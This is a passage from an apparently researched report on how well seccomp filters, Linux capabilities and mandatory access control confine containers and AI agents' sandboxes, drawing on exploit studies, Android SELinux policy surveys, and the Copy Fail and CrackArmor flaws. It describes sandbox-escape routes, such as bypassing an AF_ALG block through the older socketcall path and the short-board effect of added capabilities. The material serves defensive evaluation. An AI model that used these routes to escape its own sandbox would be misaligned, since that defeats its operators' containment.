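The full ranking has some strange results, however. Renaming a file ranks 9th and creating a folder 75th, both above ptrace at 86th and bpf at 109th. The top call, capset, appears in just one exploit, for a flaw from 2000 with the maximum severity of 10. The call shmdt also appears in one exploit but gets half the weight of capset because its flaw had a severity of 4.9. The number of published exploits also affects the ranking, so add_key, used by three exploits in the collection, outranks io_uring_register, used by two, even though their flaws are equally severe.

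The idf part may also work against the formula's purpose, because it lowers a call's weight as more exploits use it. That makes sense for close, which exploits use for housekeeping. But if attackers find many separate flaws in bpf, the growing number of bpf exploits will lower its weight too. Jang and colleagues suggest comparing exploits with harmless programs, which would help separate the two cases. They also caution that a higher-ranked call isn't always riskier than one ranked slightly below it.

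They then used the weights to score container runtimes, the programs that start and confine containers. They made each call inside a container and recorded which calls reached the host's kernel. With runc, the runtime that Docker uses, 176 of 188 calls passed straight through. With gVisor, 35 or 37 did, depending on its configuration. With Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, 43 or 44 did. Most of these involve files, since the data has to reach the host's disk.

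gVisor and Kata also make calls of their own. Opening one file inside gVisor caused ten different kinds of call on the host. An attacker has less control over these indirect calls, so Jang and colleagues think it most reasonable to reduce their weight by 90%. Each runtime's exposure score is the sum of the weights of the calls that pass through, plus a reduced amount for the indirect ones.

The separate-kernel sandboxes had 4.2 to 7.5 times less exposure than the ordinary runtimes. This supports the case for a separate kernel, but escapes would not necessarily be rarer by the same factor. The score covers calls that reach the host's kernel but leaves out flaws in gVisor or the hypervisor, and it depends on how heavily one discounts the indirect calls.

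Jang and colleagues also scored 31 versions of runc, 35 of gVisor and 22 of Kata, spanning four and a half years up to 2021. The score for runc stayed about the same, while gVisor's rose, partly because the number of calls it passed through in one mode grew from 33 to 37. Kata's fell, with one sharp drop after an upgrade to QEMU, the software that runs its virtual machines. So an update can change the protection a sandbox gives, even if nobody edits its policy.

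Some changes in the scores may not reflect changes in security. In December 2019 gVisor stopped making one indirect call, and its score got worse because the formula averages the weights of the indirect calls. Removing a low-weight call raised the average.

### Filtering sequences of calls

Every filter discussed so far checks each call separately. Kermabon-Bobinnec, Jarraya and colleagues point out in *Phoenix* (2024) that such a filter can't stop an exploit that uses only calls the container needs. Blocking those calls would break the application. But the exploit might make them in an order or with arguments that the application never uses.

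*On the Value of Sequence-Based System Call Filtering for Container Security* (2023) investigates whether exploits have enough system call sequences in common for a filter to block them by sequence. The researchers built a tool called Nimos that looks for recurring sequences in exploit programs, both by analyzing their code and by running them. They found a significant number, which they think could serve as signatures for classes of attack. They then estimated how well a filter based on these sequences would protect against a large collection of kernel vulnerabilities. Their evidence is about expected effectiveness, since they did not put such a filter into service.

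Phoenix is a working filter of this kind, meant for the period between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of a fix. Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues cite averages of about 100 days for developers to release a patch and another 422 days for vendors to update their container images.

An analyst uses system logs from an attacked container to reconstruct the sequence of system calls behind the attack. Phoenix removes details that would differ in another attack, such as process numbers and certain file names, and keeps those that the attack depends on. It then restarts the container and watches for the first call in the sequence. A seccomp filter lets all other calls through immediately. When the watched call appears, a slower monitoring program pauses it and examines its arguments, including the ones in memory that seccomp can't read. If they match those in the sequence, Phoenix starts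 watching for the next call, and it can block the attack before the sequence is complete.

This two-stage design keeps overhead low. Phoenix added an average delay of under 4% and used 98% less processor time than monitoring every call. It also stopped real vulnerabilities that existing filters did not consistently prevent.

Someone has to detect an attack before Phoenix can block the next one, and unknown and undetected attacks are outside its scope. It might also work less well for agents than for servers. A server repeats a limited set of actions, so a sequence of calls it has never made before is suspicious, whereas a coding agent constantly runs new programs, some of which could make the same calls for legitimate reasons.

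### Unknown flaws and attackers who adapt

All of these tests use known flaws or exploits. For instance, anyone who scored Docker's default profile against known flaws before April 2026 would have missed Copy Fail, which had been in the kernel for years.

A program can also have no published vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none for libkrun, the software that microsandbox uses to run its microVMs. They also found that its developers did not fuzz it (feed it large numbers of unusual inputs to expose bugs) and that no academic study had examined it. They left libkrun out of their ranking of vulnerability records instead of putting it first.

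The study of popular kernel code also counted known bugs, but it suggests where unknown ones are likely to be. Li and colleagues designed a sandbox that keeps programs on the popular kernel paths, and they report that it is significantly better than three competing designs at preventing code from triggering zero-day kernel bugs, which have no fix yet. This is a reason to block rarely used calls even if they have no known flaws. Blocking the 130 extra Python calls that had no connection to any known flaw therefore probably has some value, since some of them probably lead to rarely used code.

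Attackers who adapt are harder to account for. Rossi and colleagues also tested their filters on 535 shellcodes, short pieces of code that attackers run after taking over a program. The stricter filters blocked 98 more per server on average, an increase of about 28%. But the collection was fixed, and an attacker whose code fails because one call is blocked can rewrite it to use another call that does the same job. Jang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat public exploits as representative of private ones. They expect the core of an attack to stay the same, which is plausible for a given flaw but does little to predict which flaw an attacker will choose after seeing the filter.

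Hostile code in an agent's sandbox can make a call, see whether it fails, and try something else. It also doesn't have to fit its instructions into a hijacked server. If one reachable flaw is enough for an escape, a filter that blocks 90% of known flaws could stop most attackers who have only one exploit but very few who can keep trying.

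## What happened when working exploits were run against containers

Most of the studies described so far measured whether an attacker could still reach flawed code. To succeed, an exploit must also work on the particular kernel, get past every other control and gain something the attacker wants. Even Jang and colleagues derived their system call weights by analyzing exploit programs, without running them against a filter.

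Estimates are still more common than tests. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, reports that matching sequences of system calls could stop 60–86% of the exploits that Confine's filters miss. In *BEACON* (2025), Kang, Marin and colleagues generated seccomp filters and lists of Linux capabilities for popular containers, then assessed them against 45 known vulnerabilities. They report that these policies protected 87% of containers on average, compared with 60% for tools based on static analysis. However, they demonstrated the protection with working exploits for only two vulnerabilities.

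In the main study that ran exploits in bulk, *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues tried 88 public exploits on ordinary Linux and on Docker containers with default settings. In the containers, 50 of them (56.82%) still worked. Researchers still cite this figure, but not always correctly. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), for example, attributes the successes to misconfiguration, although Lin and colleagues used Docker's defaults.

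### Two experiments behind one percentage

In October 2017 Lin and colleagues took the latest 100 Linux exploits in each of four categories from Exploit-DB, a public archive. They discarded those unlikely to matter for containers, such as attacks on web browsers, which left 223 exploits involving 148 vulnerabilities. Of these, 41 failed even on ordinary Linux, often because the vulnerable version of the program was no longer available. When several of the remaining exploits attacked the same kind of software in a similar way, they kept only one. However, they kept every exploit for privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more power over the machine than the system should allow.

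The table shows how many of the 88 still worked against a container. One exploit appears in two rows because it had two effects.

| Effect of the exploit | Attacks on programs in the container | Attacks on the kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks sensitive information | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Gives remote control | 31 of 31 | none tested | 31 of 31 |
| Denies service | 9 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 11 of 15 |
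| Escalates privileges | 0 of 7 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 37 |
| All | 44 of 51 | 6 of 37 | 50 of 88 |

The two middle columns come from different experiments. To test attacks on programs, the researchers put a vulnerable program in a container and attacked it from outside. The container rarely helped, which is unsurprising because a container doesn't fix a web application that accepts malicious database queries. To test attacks on the kernel, they ran the exploit inside a container on a machine with a vulnerable kernel.

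Only the six successful kernel exploits were attacks from inside the container, although the study's abstract describes all 50 successes that way. Hostile code run by an agent is already inside, so the kernel results are the relevant ones for escapes, and the success rate there was 16%. Two of the six only denied service, leaving four exploits out of 30 that gave the attacker full control.

Some of the other successful exploits were easy to prevent. Linux control groups, or cgroups, can limit how much processor time and memory a container uses, but Docker sets no such limits by default. When Lin and colleagues added them, five more denial-of-service attacks failed.

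### What stopped the privilege escalation exploits

Lin and colleagues then studied the 37 privilege escalation exploits individually, reading and debugging the code to find out which controls had stopped each one. Tallying their results gives roughly these totals:

| Control | Exploits it stopped (of 37) | Exploits that no other control stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Linux capabilities | 30 | 18 |
| Seccomp | 11 | 2 |
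| Namespaces | 8 | 0 |
| Mandatory access control | 5 | 0 |
| Cgroups | 1 | 0 |

Linux capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (MAC) together stopped 32 of the 37 exploits (86%), while namespaces and cgroups together stopped eight (22%). Namespaces help little once an exploit has taken over the kernel that maintains them. They stopped seven exploits that worked by changing protected files, such as the list of user accounts, because the container had its own copies and the host's stayed intact. The eighth exploit failed because it needed a hardware device that the container didn't have.

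Restricting Linux capabilities blocked exploits in two ways. Seven exploits needed CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets a process configure the network, to reach the flawed code. Docker doesn't grant it by default, so those exploits failed at the start. The other 23 failed because of a limit on the capabilities that any process in the container can acquire. An attacker could become root, but root in a default Docker container had only 14 of the 38 Linux capabilities that existed then.

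Lin and colleagues counted an exploit as a failure unless it gained all 38 capabilities. That definition is reasonable for judging control of the host, but an attacker who is root inside an agent's container can still read and change everything there, and may be better placed to try a second exploit. The 23 cases also show that the limit worked even where the attacker could reach the flaw, a benefit that counts of reachable flaws don't measure.

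Seccomp is probably more useful than the table suggests. The two exploits that it alone stopped both attacked the same flaw in the kernel keyring. But the tests used Docker's permissive default filter, which overlaps heavily with the limits on Linux capabilities. A filter built for one program might have stopped more. MAC mainly stopped exploits that had to mount a file system, and the default seccomp filter also blocks mounting.

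The researchers also found that exploits run from inside a container could usually get around protections built into the kernel and the processor, such as loading the kernel at a random memory address.

### How the controls depend on one another

Granting CAP_NET_ADMIN would have let the seven exploits that need it succeed, raising the number of successes from four to 11. Lin and colleagues consider such a grant realistic because some containers need to configure their network.

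All 11 exploits used the same kernel function to give themselves full privileges. Lin and colleagues stopped all of them, with negligible overhead, by adding fewer than ten lines of code that make the function refuse such requests from inside a container. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the check by changing the kernel's records directly.

Two controls that stop the same exploit don't always back each other up. Seccomp and MAC back each other up against mounting file systems, because the exploit works only if both allow it. In the attacks on protected files, however, a mistake in either namespaces or Linux capabilities is enough to let the attack through. The attacker succeeds if the host's account file is visible in the container or if the container has all 38 Linux capabilities.

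Adding a Linux capability to a container can also loosen its system call filter, because Docker's filter permits some calls only if the container has the matching capability. For example, an administrator who adds the capability for debugging other processes also opens the debugging call in the filter, perhaps without realizing it. Lin and colleagues warn that a loose set of capabilities can undo a strict filter in this way. They call this the "short board effect", after the barrel that holds water only up to its shortest board.

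Daytona, an AI sandbox product, has an extreme version of this problem. Its privileged mode turns off both Docker's default filter and AppArmor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona hard-codes this mode, so operators can't add seccomp, AppArmor, a user namespace or no_new_privs without changing the source code.

The dependence can also be useful, because one control can make up for another's lack of precision. Few filters can block the socket call, for example. Kang and colleagues point out that removing CAP_NET_RAW leaves ordinary connections working but stops code from creating raw sockets, which a compromised container could use to attack its neighbors. Docker grants CAP_NET_RAW by default. Google Cloud's *gVisor* describes a 2020 kernel flaw that required this capability and could give an attacker root access. An agent's test suite rarely needs raw sockets, so removing the capability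 would have prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw with little disruption to the agent's work.

### A larger review that tested other defenses

Haq, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, assembled a newer set of 51 vulnerabilities. Only one is in the Linux kernel. The others are in web servers, databases, libraries and similar software, so the set mostly covers attacks on programs in containers and has little bearing on escapes.

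Haq and colleagues first tested four scanners that search container images for known vulnerabilities. They left out six vulnerabilities because the affected software was unavailable. Of the remaining 45, the weakest scanner found 7% and the two best found 42% each. Combining the three strongest scanners raised the share found to only 47%.

The researchers also tested programs that detect attacks from unusual patterns of system calls. They ran each application under a normal workload for seven minutes, launched the exploit in the fourth minute, and recorded how often the container made each call in every tenth of a second. The two best methods detected around 80% of the attack data when trained on similar data, and about 20 percentage points less on a new set of exploits. A method trained only on normal activity detected 62% of the attack data but wrongly flagged 54% of the normal data.

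The detectors may have looked worse than they were because the researchers labeled everything after the third minute as malicious, although the normal workload was still running. Even so, false alarms would probably be a bigger problem with coding agents than with servers.

The review lists success rates that other researchers reported for defenses based on security policies, but it does not itself test how well seccomp, MAC or Linux capabilities stop the 51 exploits. Of the 15 such defenses with a reported rate, ten scored 100%. An automatic generator of seccomp filters scored 33%, and a tool that writes AppArmor rules scored 25%. Each team chose its own attacks, so these rates can't establish which defense is best. Lin and colleagues' kernel change, for example, scored 100% on the same 11 exploits they had designed it around.

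Haq and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they tested can fully protect a container. They also found a shortage of shared data for comparing detectors. They recommend combining scanning, monitoring and minimal privileges.

### Evidence from current kernels

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 test at a similar scale on current kernels with current defaults. The evidence from 2026 is mostly tests of single exploits and vendors' assessments of their own products.

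Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* describes a test of one privilege escalation exploit on OpenShift, the company's container platform. The kernel was vulnerable, but the exploit had to create a user namespace to gain the privileges needed to reach the flaw. It could not create one in a default container. It also failed in a container running as root. In a privileged container running as root with seccomp switched off, the exploit created the namespace, but SELinux blocked the next step and the attack failed.

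MAC stopped no exploit by itself in the 2018 sample, but here it stopped one after the tester had removed the other main controls. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Red Hat sells OpenShift, the test covered one exploit, and a privileged container may offer other routes to the host that the tester didn't try.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* cover more flaws but don't describe any exploit tests. Between April 30 and May 14, 2026, Google published five bulletins on kernel flaws that could let an attacker gain root privileges on its container service. Autopilot, the version of the service in which Google manages most security settings, was safe by default in four of the five cases. The exception was Copy Fail, the flaw that also got past Docker's defaults.

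In three of the four cases, the bulletins link the protection to the default seccomp profile or the absence of CAP_NET_ADMIN, and warn that containers with CAP_NET_ADMIN may be vulnerable. Google Cloud gave the same warning about another kernel flaw in January 2026, so the permission that determined the outcome of seven exploits in 2018 still matters. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot security measures*, customers can enable CAP_NET_ADMIN for service meshes, which manage network traffic between programs, but a coding agent would seldom need it.

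The bulletins also advise customers to use Google's gVisor-based sandbox rather than rely on containers as a security boundary. None of the five flaws affected that sandbox. The gVisor project's record of serious vulnerabilities, drawn largely from Google's bulletins, lists 28 of 28 as stopped in 2025 and 24 of 25 so far in 2026. The list is selective, comes from the product's developers, and does not report a test for each flaw. Still, separate kernels did well against Copy Fail and the other recent flaws, including some that container defaults did not stop.

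### How far the samples can be trusted

The 2018 percentages come from machines on which Lin and colleagues deliberately installed kernels with known, unpatched flaws. All of these exploits should fail on a machine with the relevant fixes, so the results are most useful as a guide to the period after attackers learn of a flaw and before the host's owner fixes it.

The sample is also small. If the 30 kernel privilege escalation exploits were a random sample, four successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 31%. But the exploits weren't a random sample, and they target only about 17 separate flaws or groups of related flaws, with five exploits targeting the same one. When an exploit worked on several Linux distributions, Lin and colleagues tested it on the distribution that supported more security controls, which probably lowered the success rate.

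The sample doesn't cover newer kernel features such as io_uring, which Linux added in 2019 and which accounts for several of the flaws in gVisor's record. Docker now blocks io_uring by default, so both the attacks and the defenses have changed since the test.

The sample also leaves out flaws in container runtimes, which can let attackers escape without a kernel bug. *Towards Improving Container Security* examines 59 vulnerabilities in 11 runtimes and finds nine public exploits that escape from a container. All nine relied on some part of the host that had leaked into the container. In June 2026 Google Cloud reported five flaws in its runtime, containerd, that affected every configuration of the service. To exploit them, attackers needed permission to create new containers, which most agents don't need.

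Another weakness is that Lin and colleagues selected exploits written for Linux in general, because no collection aimed at containers existed. An exploit's author may have had no reason to work around Docker's restrictions. The exploit's failure in a container shows that the published version doesn't work there, but a skilled attacker or an AI model with enough attempts might be able to adapt it.

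Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to run old exploits in their comparison of AI sandboxes. They argue that each run tests one program rather than a class of flaws, and that the sandbox's architecture would make most results trivial. For example, an exploit for a Linux feature that gVisor doesn't implement will fail there however gVisor is configured. This is a good reason not to use such tests to rank different kinds of sandbox. But among containers that share a kernel, running exploits under different settings can reveal dependencies that don't appear in a list of blocked calls, such as the effect of adding CAP_NET_ADMIN.

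## What mandatory access control adds to a system call filter

A seccomp filter runs before the kernel has looked up what a system call refers to, so it can't apply different rules to different files. Mandatory access control (MAC) runs after the kernel has found the file, socket or process, so its rules can apply to that object. For example, MAC can let a program read the project folder but not the login keys. The same rule also applies whichever system call the program uses, which matters because several calls often lead to the same operation.

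### How SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock decide

SELinux gives every process, file and socket a label with four fields (user, role, type and security level). Access decisions depend mainly on the type. When a process tries to use an object, the kernel looks for a rule that matches the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of object and the action. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study of phone makers' policies, gives the example of a rule that lets any process of the type "untrusted_app" open and read ordinary files of the type "app_data_file". If no rule matches, the kernel refuses access, even if the process runs as root.

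The file system stores a file's label with the file, so giving the file a second name doesn't change who can read it. But somebody has to label everything correctly before the rules work.

AppArmor instead uses profiles, which are text files that list the paths a program may read, write or run, along with other permissions such as the kinds of network socket it may create. Profiles are easier to write than an SELinux policy because nobody has to label the files first. But the rules apply to a file's path. If a program can create a hard link to a forbidden file inside a folder it may read, it can read the file through that link, so the profile also has to restrict link creation. On hosts with AppArmor, Docker applies one default profile to a whole container, so an agent's shell, compiler and tests all run under the same rules.

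Administrators write the policies for SELinux and AppArmor, whereas Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2021) describes the goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole file system, on top of any controls the system already has. The program lists the kinds of access to restrict, adds exceptions for particular folders or ports, and then applies the rules to itself. After that, neither the program nor any program it starts can remove the rules. Sandlock uses Landlock this way to confine an agent's commands.

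Landlock originally restricted only file access. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* now also lists TCP and UDP traffic, signals to other processes, and the use of namespaces and Linux capabilities. The last two are recent and don't appear in the documentation for version 7.2. Since older kernels support fewer restrictions, the documentation recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks which restrictions the kernel supports and applies only those. The program then still works on older kernels, but its sandbox can be much weaker there without the user noticing.

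Landlock has two other gaps. If a program leaves a kind of access off its list of those to restrict, that access generally stays open, as it would with a blocklist. Landlock's network rules also apply to ports, not to particular machines. An example in the Linux kernel documentation permits connections to port 443, which encrypted websites use, so hostile code under that rule could still send data to almost any website.

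### What Android's policy stopped

Much of the evidence on MAC comes from Android, which has fully enforced an SELinux policy since version 5. Android phones run apps from strangers next to the owner's private data, and an agent's sandbox on a developer's machine has a similar problem.

*Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (Smalley and Craig, 2013) describes the original version, which Smalley and Craig built at the US National Security Agency. They wrote the policy from Android's normal behavior before reading about the exploits they would test it on, so they could not have fitted the rules to the attacks. They analyzed and tested seven public exploits that gave an attacker root access.

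| Exploit | Where the flaw was | Result under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | A system service that trusted forged messages | Blocked |
| Exploid | Another service with the same flaw | Blocked |
| Zimperlich | A service that did not notice when it failed to give up root | Ran as root, without root's powers |
| RageAgainstTheCage | Another service with the same flaw | Ran as root, without root's powers |
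| KillingInTheNameOf | A shared-memory feature of Android's kernel | Blocked |
| psneuter | The same feature | Triggered the flaw, but the attacker's shell stayed confined |
| Mempodroid | The kernel's check on writing to another process's memory | Blocked, once a helper program had its own policy |

None of the seven exploits gave the attacker full control. Three of them worked, and the mandatory access control policy only limited what the attacker could do afterwards. Ordinary Linux permissions can't do this, because they let root do almost anything.

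GingerBreak failed at its first stage, when it tried to collect information about its target. A determined attacker might have got around that, so Smalley and Craig lifted the rule that had stopped it and ran the exploit again. They repeated this at each later stage. The policy stopped GingerBreak at four stages in all, and after they allowed all four, the attacker got a root shell that had no administrator powers.

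The Mempodroid exploit took over a helper program that lets developers debug their own apps. At first the helper had no policy of its own, which contained the attack but also stopped the helper from working. Smalley and Craig then changed the helper and wrote a policy that granted it only three Linux capabilities. The helper worked again, and the exploit failed completely.

They also examined three apps, including Skype, that had stored private data in files any other app could read. Under ordinary Linux permissions, the app that creates a file controls who can read it, so a mistake in the app can expose its data. The SELinux policy assigned each app and its files their own category, and the kernel blocked access from other categories regardless of the permissions the app had set. An agent's sandbox could use the same method to keep one project's code from reading another project's files.

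The slowdown was small. One benchmark's average score fell from 4,173 to 4,165, well within the variation between runs. File creation slowed the most, because the kernel has to write a label for each file. Creating 1,000 empty files took 0.44 seconds instead of 0.38, or about 16% longer. A coding agent that installs packages creates many small files, so it would slow down more than most programs.

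Seven exploits is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own policy. Four of the seven attacked privileged services outside the kernel, where mandatory access control is most useful. Smalley and Craig state that SELinux cannot stop anything the policy allows or block "all or even most kernel vulnerabilities".

Later figures on kernel flaws vary widely. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which Android 8's official policy could block almost 50% of kernel bugs. In the container tests by Lin and colleagues, MAC stopped only five of 37 privilege escalation exploits, and other controls would also have stopped all five. The difference is probably due largely to the policies, since Android's rules block apps from accessing most hardware drivers, while a container's default profile has to work for every kind of program.

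Im, Chen and Wallach (2018), in *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, seem more pessimistic about drivers. They examined 234 serious Android vulnerabilities and set aside 128 as hardware and driver problems beyond the policy's scope. That exclusion seems too strict, because a policy can't repair a driver but can stop an app from opening it. Yu and colleagues describe a flawed storage driver that Google's policy let only one system service use, so ordinary apps couldn't reach the flaw. Some phone makers then added two rules that opened another route to it.

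How much a policy can restrict also depends on how developers have divided the software into processes. In 2015 researchers disclosed Stagefright, a flaw in Android's media library that could give attackers more power than an ordinary app has. A single media server handled cameras, audio, video and copy protection, so it needed permissions for all four. In early 2016 Google split it into several services with fewer permissions each, and Im and colleagues found that none of them kept the old server's permission to write ordinary files. An agent's container resembles the old media server, since everything the agent runs normally shares one label or profile. To benefit fully from MAC, a designer would have to run package installation, tests and network access as separate processes under separate policies.

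### How often real policies are too broad

Google maintains Android's base policy in public, and Im and colleagues analyzed 16,100 changes to it between January 2012 and August 2018. They counted "boxes" rather than rules, because one rule can cover thousands of cases. A box is one type of process performing one action on one class and type of object, such as apps reading files of a certain type.

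In 2013, a Google engineer put every process into an "unconfined" group that could do almost anything. The change cut the number of rules from 1,000 to 200, which made the policy look much simpler, but it raised the number of boxes from 214,000 to 2,315,000. The engineer wrote that the change "prevents denials from being generated by the base policy" and that Google would tighten the rules over time. Tightening them took about a year and a half, and the group was no longer in use by Android 6.

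(The same problem affects counts of blocked system calls, and it seems to be worse for MAC. A filter has a few hundred calls to cover, whereas Android's policy in 2017 had 1,603 permissions before anyone multiplied them by the types of process and object.)

The number of boxes kept growing after that, faster than exponentially. By Android 9, five rules accounted for more than 110,000 boxes, and one of these let nearly every process look up the details of nearly every file and folder. Rules also overlapped. In one case, 23 rules granted the same permission, so removing one of them would have changed nothing. Im and colleagues warn that the policy may eventually become too complex for people to understand.

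Phone makers add their own rules to Google's default SEAndroid policy. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) found common patterns of mistakes in policies from Android 5 devices. Google had just begun to require a confined policy for every process, and *SELint* (2016), a paper on a tool for checking policies, says that many makers wrote their rules hastily. All the makers had modified the default policy, and most of the modified policies contained the common mistakes.

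Yu and colleagues later did this on a much larger scale, with 774 system images from 72 makers. Nobody has a list of which rules are too broad, so they trained a classifier to distinguish the "allow" rules in Google's own policy from its "neverallow" rules, which stop a developer from building a policy that breaks them but don't run on the phone. If the classifier matched a maker's "allow" rule to the kind of thing Google forbids, the researchers counted the rule as risky or unnecessary.

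Yu and colleagues traced these permissions to 7,111 distinct rules. The classifier flagged about 5% of the permissions makers added in Android 5, 13% in Android 6, 8% in Android 7, 10% in Android 8 and 20% in Android 9, though the paper's introduction gives 18% for Android 9. They suggest that the later rise came from a reorganization in Android 8, after which makers had to maintain separate policies for their own hardware. Google's policy also became much more detailed in those versions, so some of the increase may come from a stricter standard.

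The classifier was right 98.5% of the time on rules from Google's policy that it had not seen, but it was less accurate on a real phone. The researchers manually checked 368 permissions it had flagged on a Huawei P20. They confirmed 283 (77%) as unnecessary and overly permissive, rejected 40 and couldn't settle the other 45. If that phone is typical, the true share of excess permissions in Android 9 would be closer to 15% than 20%, not counting any that the classifier missed.

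Many of the mistakes seem to have been accidental:

- Makers wrote 692 of the rules for very large groups, such as all apps or all processes with network access.
- 308 rules were for testing or debugging and should not have been in phones on sale.
- Makers kept rules that Google had removed, in 393 cases. One allowed a phone's startup process to reload the security policy, and attackers had used this to get around SELinux.
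- Nearly 10% of the flagged permissions went to apps from outside developers, which should not need any device-specific rules.

Group membership also gave some processes permissions they didn't need. On some Huawei phones, a process that appears to handle infrared signals belonged to the audio services group and so received all of that group's permissions. Nearly half of the flagged permissions on the P20 came from misuse of this group.

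Some of the excess grants were serious. On one Asus device, any app could contact the service that sets the screen-lock password. Yu and colleagues added that rule to an emulated phone and changed the password, but they needed a separate kernel flaw to get past the service's own check on who was calling. The excess grant had removed one of two barriers to the attack and left the service's check in place, which shows why layers help. They reported problems to seven makers, and four confirmed them.

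Developers often create broad rules with audit2allow, a tool that reads the log of refused actions and writes rules to permit them. This is an easy way to get a broken program working. Someone setting up an agent's sandbox will probably be tempted to do the same, because an agent tries many things and produces many refusals. Like a list built from traces, the resulting rules would permit whatever hostile code had tried.

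These surveys all cover SELinux on phones. There appears to be no comparable survey of AppArmor profiles or of the MAC policies that confine AI agents, so the percentages are only a rough guide. An agent's sandbox usually needs a far smaller policy than a phone, which should make mistakes easier to find.

### Copy Fail and Docker's two fixes

After researchers disclosed the Linux kernel vulnerability Copy Fail on April 29, 2026, Docker's developers tried both system call filtering and mandatory access control within a few days. The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a corrected kernel, and Ubuntu still lacked one when Docker published its account on May 27. For several days, many users could address the problem only through Docker's software. The vulnerability was serious for containers because they share the affected part of the kernel, so an attack in one could affect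 the host and other containers.

An attacker had to create an AF_ALG socket, which gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. Docker's default profile allowed these sockets, although hardly any container needed them. SecWest's *Copy Fail Mitigation* lists a few specialized tools and some unusual configurations as legitimate users. Disk encryption, OpenSSH and standard builds of OpenSSL don't need these sockets.

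A seccomp filter can block AF_ALG sockets requested through the socket call, because the call's first argument is the address family and the filter can read it. But Linux also has an older call, socketcall, which handles every kind of socket operation and takes the real arguments from memory the filter can't read. The filter therefore can't distinguish a request for an AF_ALG socket from a request for an ordinary internet connection. With seccomp alone, Docker could either allow socketcall for everything or block it for everything.

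Docker blocked socketcall in version 29.4.2, on May 1. Linux had offered direct socket calls to 32-bit programs since version 4.3, and Docker's developers assumed that only old programs still used socketcall. But programs built with Go for 32-bit Intel processors always use it, as do programs that rely on older versions of the standard C library. Users found that the change cut off network connections for SteamCMD, which installs game servers, and for some Windows programs running on Linux through Wine.

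Docker offered those users a looser profile that allowed the older call, but any container using that profile was again exposed to Copy Fail. Docker also could not leave the call open and assume that only 32-bit containers were at risk, because code in ordinary 64-bit containers can reach it too.

Docker's solution in version 29.4.3, on May 6, was to make the decision later. AppArmor and SELinux can check a request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has read the arguments from memory, so the check doesn't depend on which call they came from. Docker added one line to its AppArmor profile and a small module to the SELinux policy, both of which refuse only AF_ALG sockets. It lifted the seccomp block on the older call and kept the filter's narrower rule for the direct call.

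| Docker version | AF_ALG through the direct call | AF_ALG through the older call | Other 32-bit networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29.4.2 | Open | Open | Works |
| 29.4.2 | Blocked | Blocked | Broken for many programs |
| 29.4.3, with AppArmor or SELinux active | Blocked | Blocked | Works |
| 29.4.3, with neither active | Blocked | Open | Works |

The last row is easy to overlook because Docker writes near the top of its account that users of version 29.4.3 are not exposed, and acknowledges only at the end that the older path stays open on systems without MAC. According to Docker's release notes, SELinux protects a machine only if an administrator has switched on SELinux support in Docker, which is off by default. AppArmor users could also have been left exposed, because before this release, changes to Docker's default AppArmor profile took effect only after the whole machine rebooted,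 not when Docker restarted.

More precise rules would have helped even before the flaw was known. A default that left out unneeded socket types would have blocked the direct route to Copy Fail for years, with little loss of compatibility. But someone would also have had to think of blocking the route through the older call. Docker's filter already blocked another socket type, AF_VSOCK, which programs use to communicate with virtual machines, but programs could get around that block in the same way by using the older call. Docker closed this gap on September 3, about four months after it had solved the same problem for AF_ALG.

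MAC rules can also break programs. On November 24 Docker fixed a default AppArmor profile that had stopped processes in the same container from signaling or tracing one another on recent versions of Ubuntu. A coding agent sends signals when it stops a stuck test and traces processes when it runs a debugger.

### Flaws in MAC, and machines without it

SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock are part of the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore them or change their rules. They can help against a kernel flaw only by keeping code from reaching it or, as in some of the Android cases, by limiting what the attacker gains. Copy Fail let code alter the contents of files it was only allowed to read, so a MAC rule against writing to those files would not have stopped it. The rule about creating sockets stopped it by keeping code from reaching the flaw.

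MAC also adds code to the kernel, and that code can have flaws. In March 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed nine such flaws in AppArmor and named them CrackArmor. According to the University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor*, they affected every kernel since version 4.11 on machines where AppArmor was on. Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) reports that more than 12.6 million business Linux systems run AppArmor by default.

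The consequences ranged from crashes to removing security controls and gaining root. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, explains in *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* that an attacker on a machine without containers had to trick a privileged program into misusing its authority, but hostile code in a container image did not. Canonical therefore considered a container escape possible in theory, though nobody had demonstrated one at the time. The risk would be greater where an agent downloads and runs unfamiliar images.

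Johansen (2026), in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately*, told users that only updating the kernel or disabling AppArmor would fully solve the problem. Updating was much the better choice, because anyone who disabled AppArmor in March and left it off would not have benefited from the AppArmor rule that Docker added against Copy Fail in May. Still, the flaws count against MAC, since they meant that AppArmor had been adding to the attack surface it was meant to reduce since 2017.

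Qualys found nine flaws in AppArmor in one audit. This could mean that AppArmor is unusually weak, or just that Qualys looked harder than anyone had before. Without similar audits of SELinux and Landlock, the flaws are not a reason to prefer either of them.

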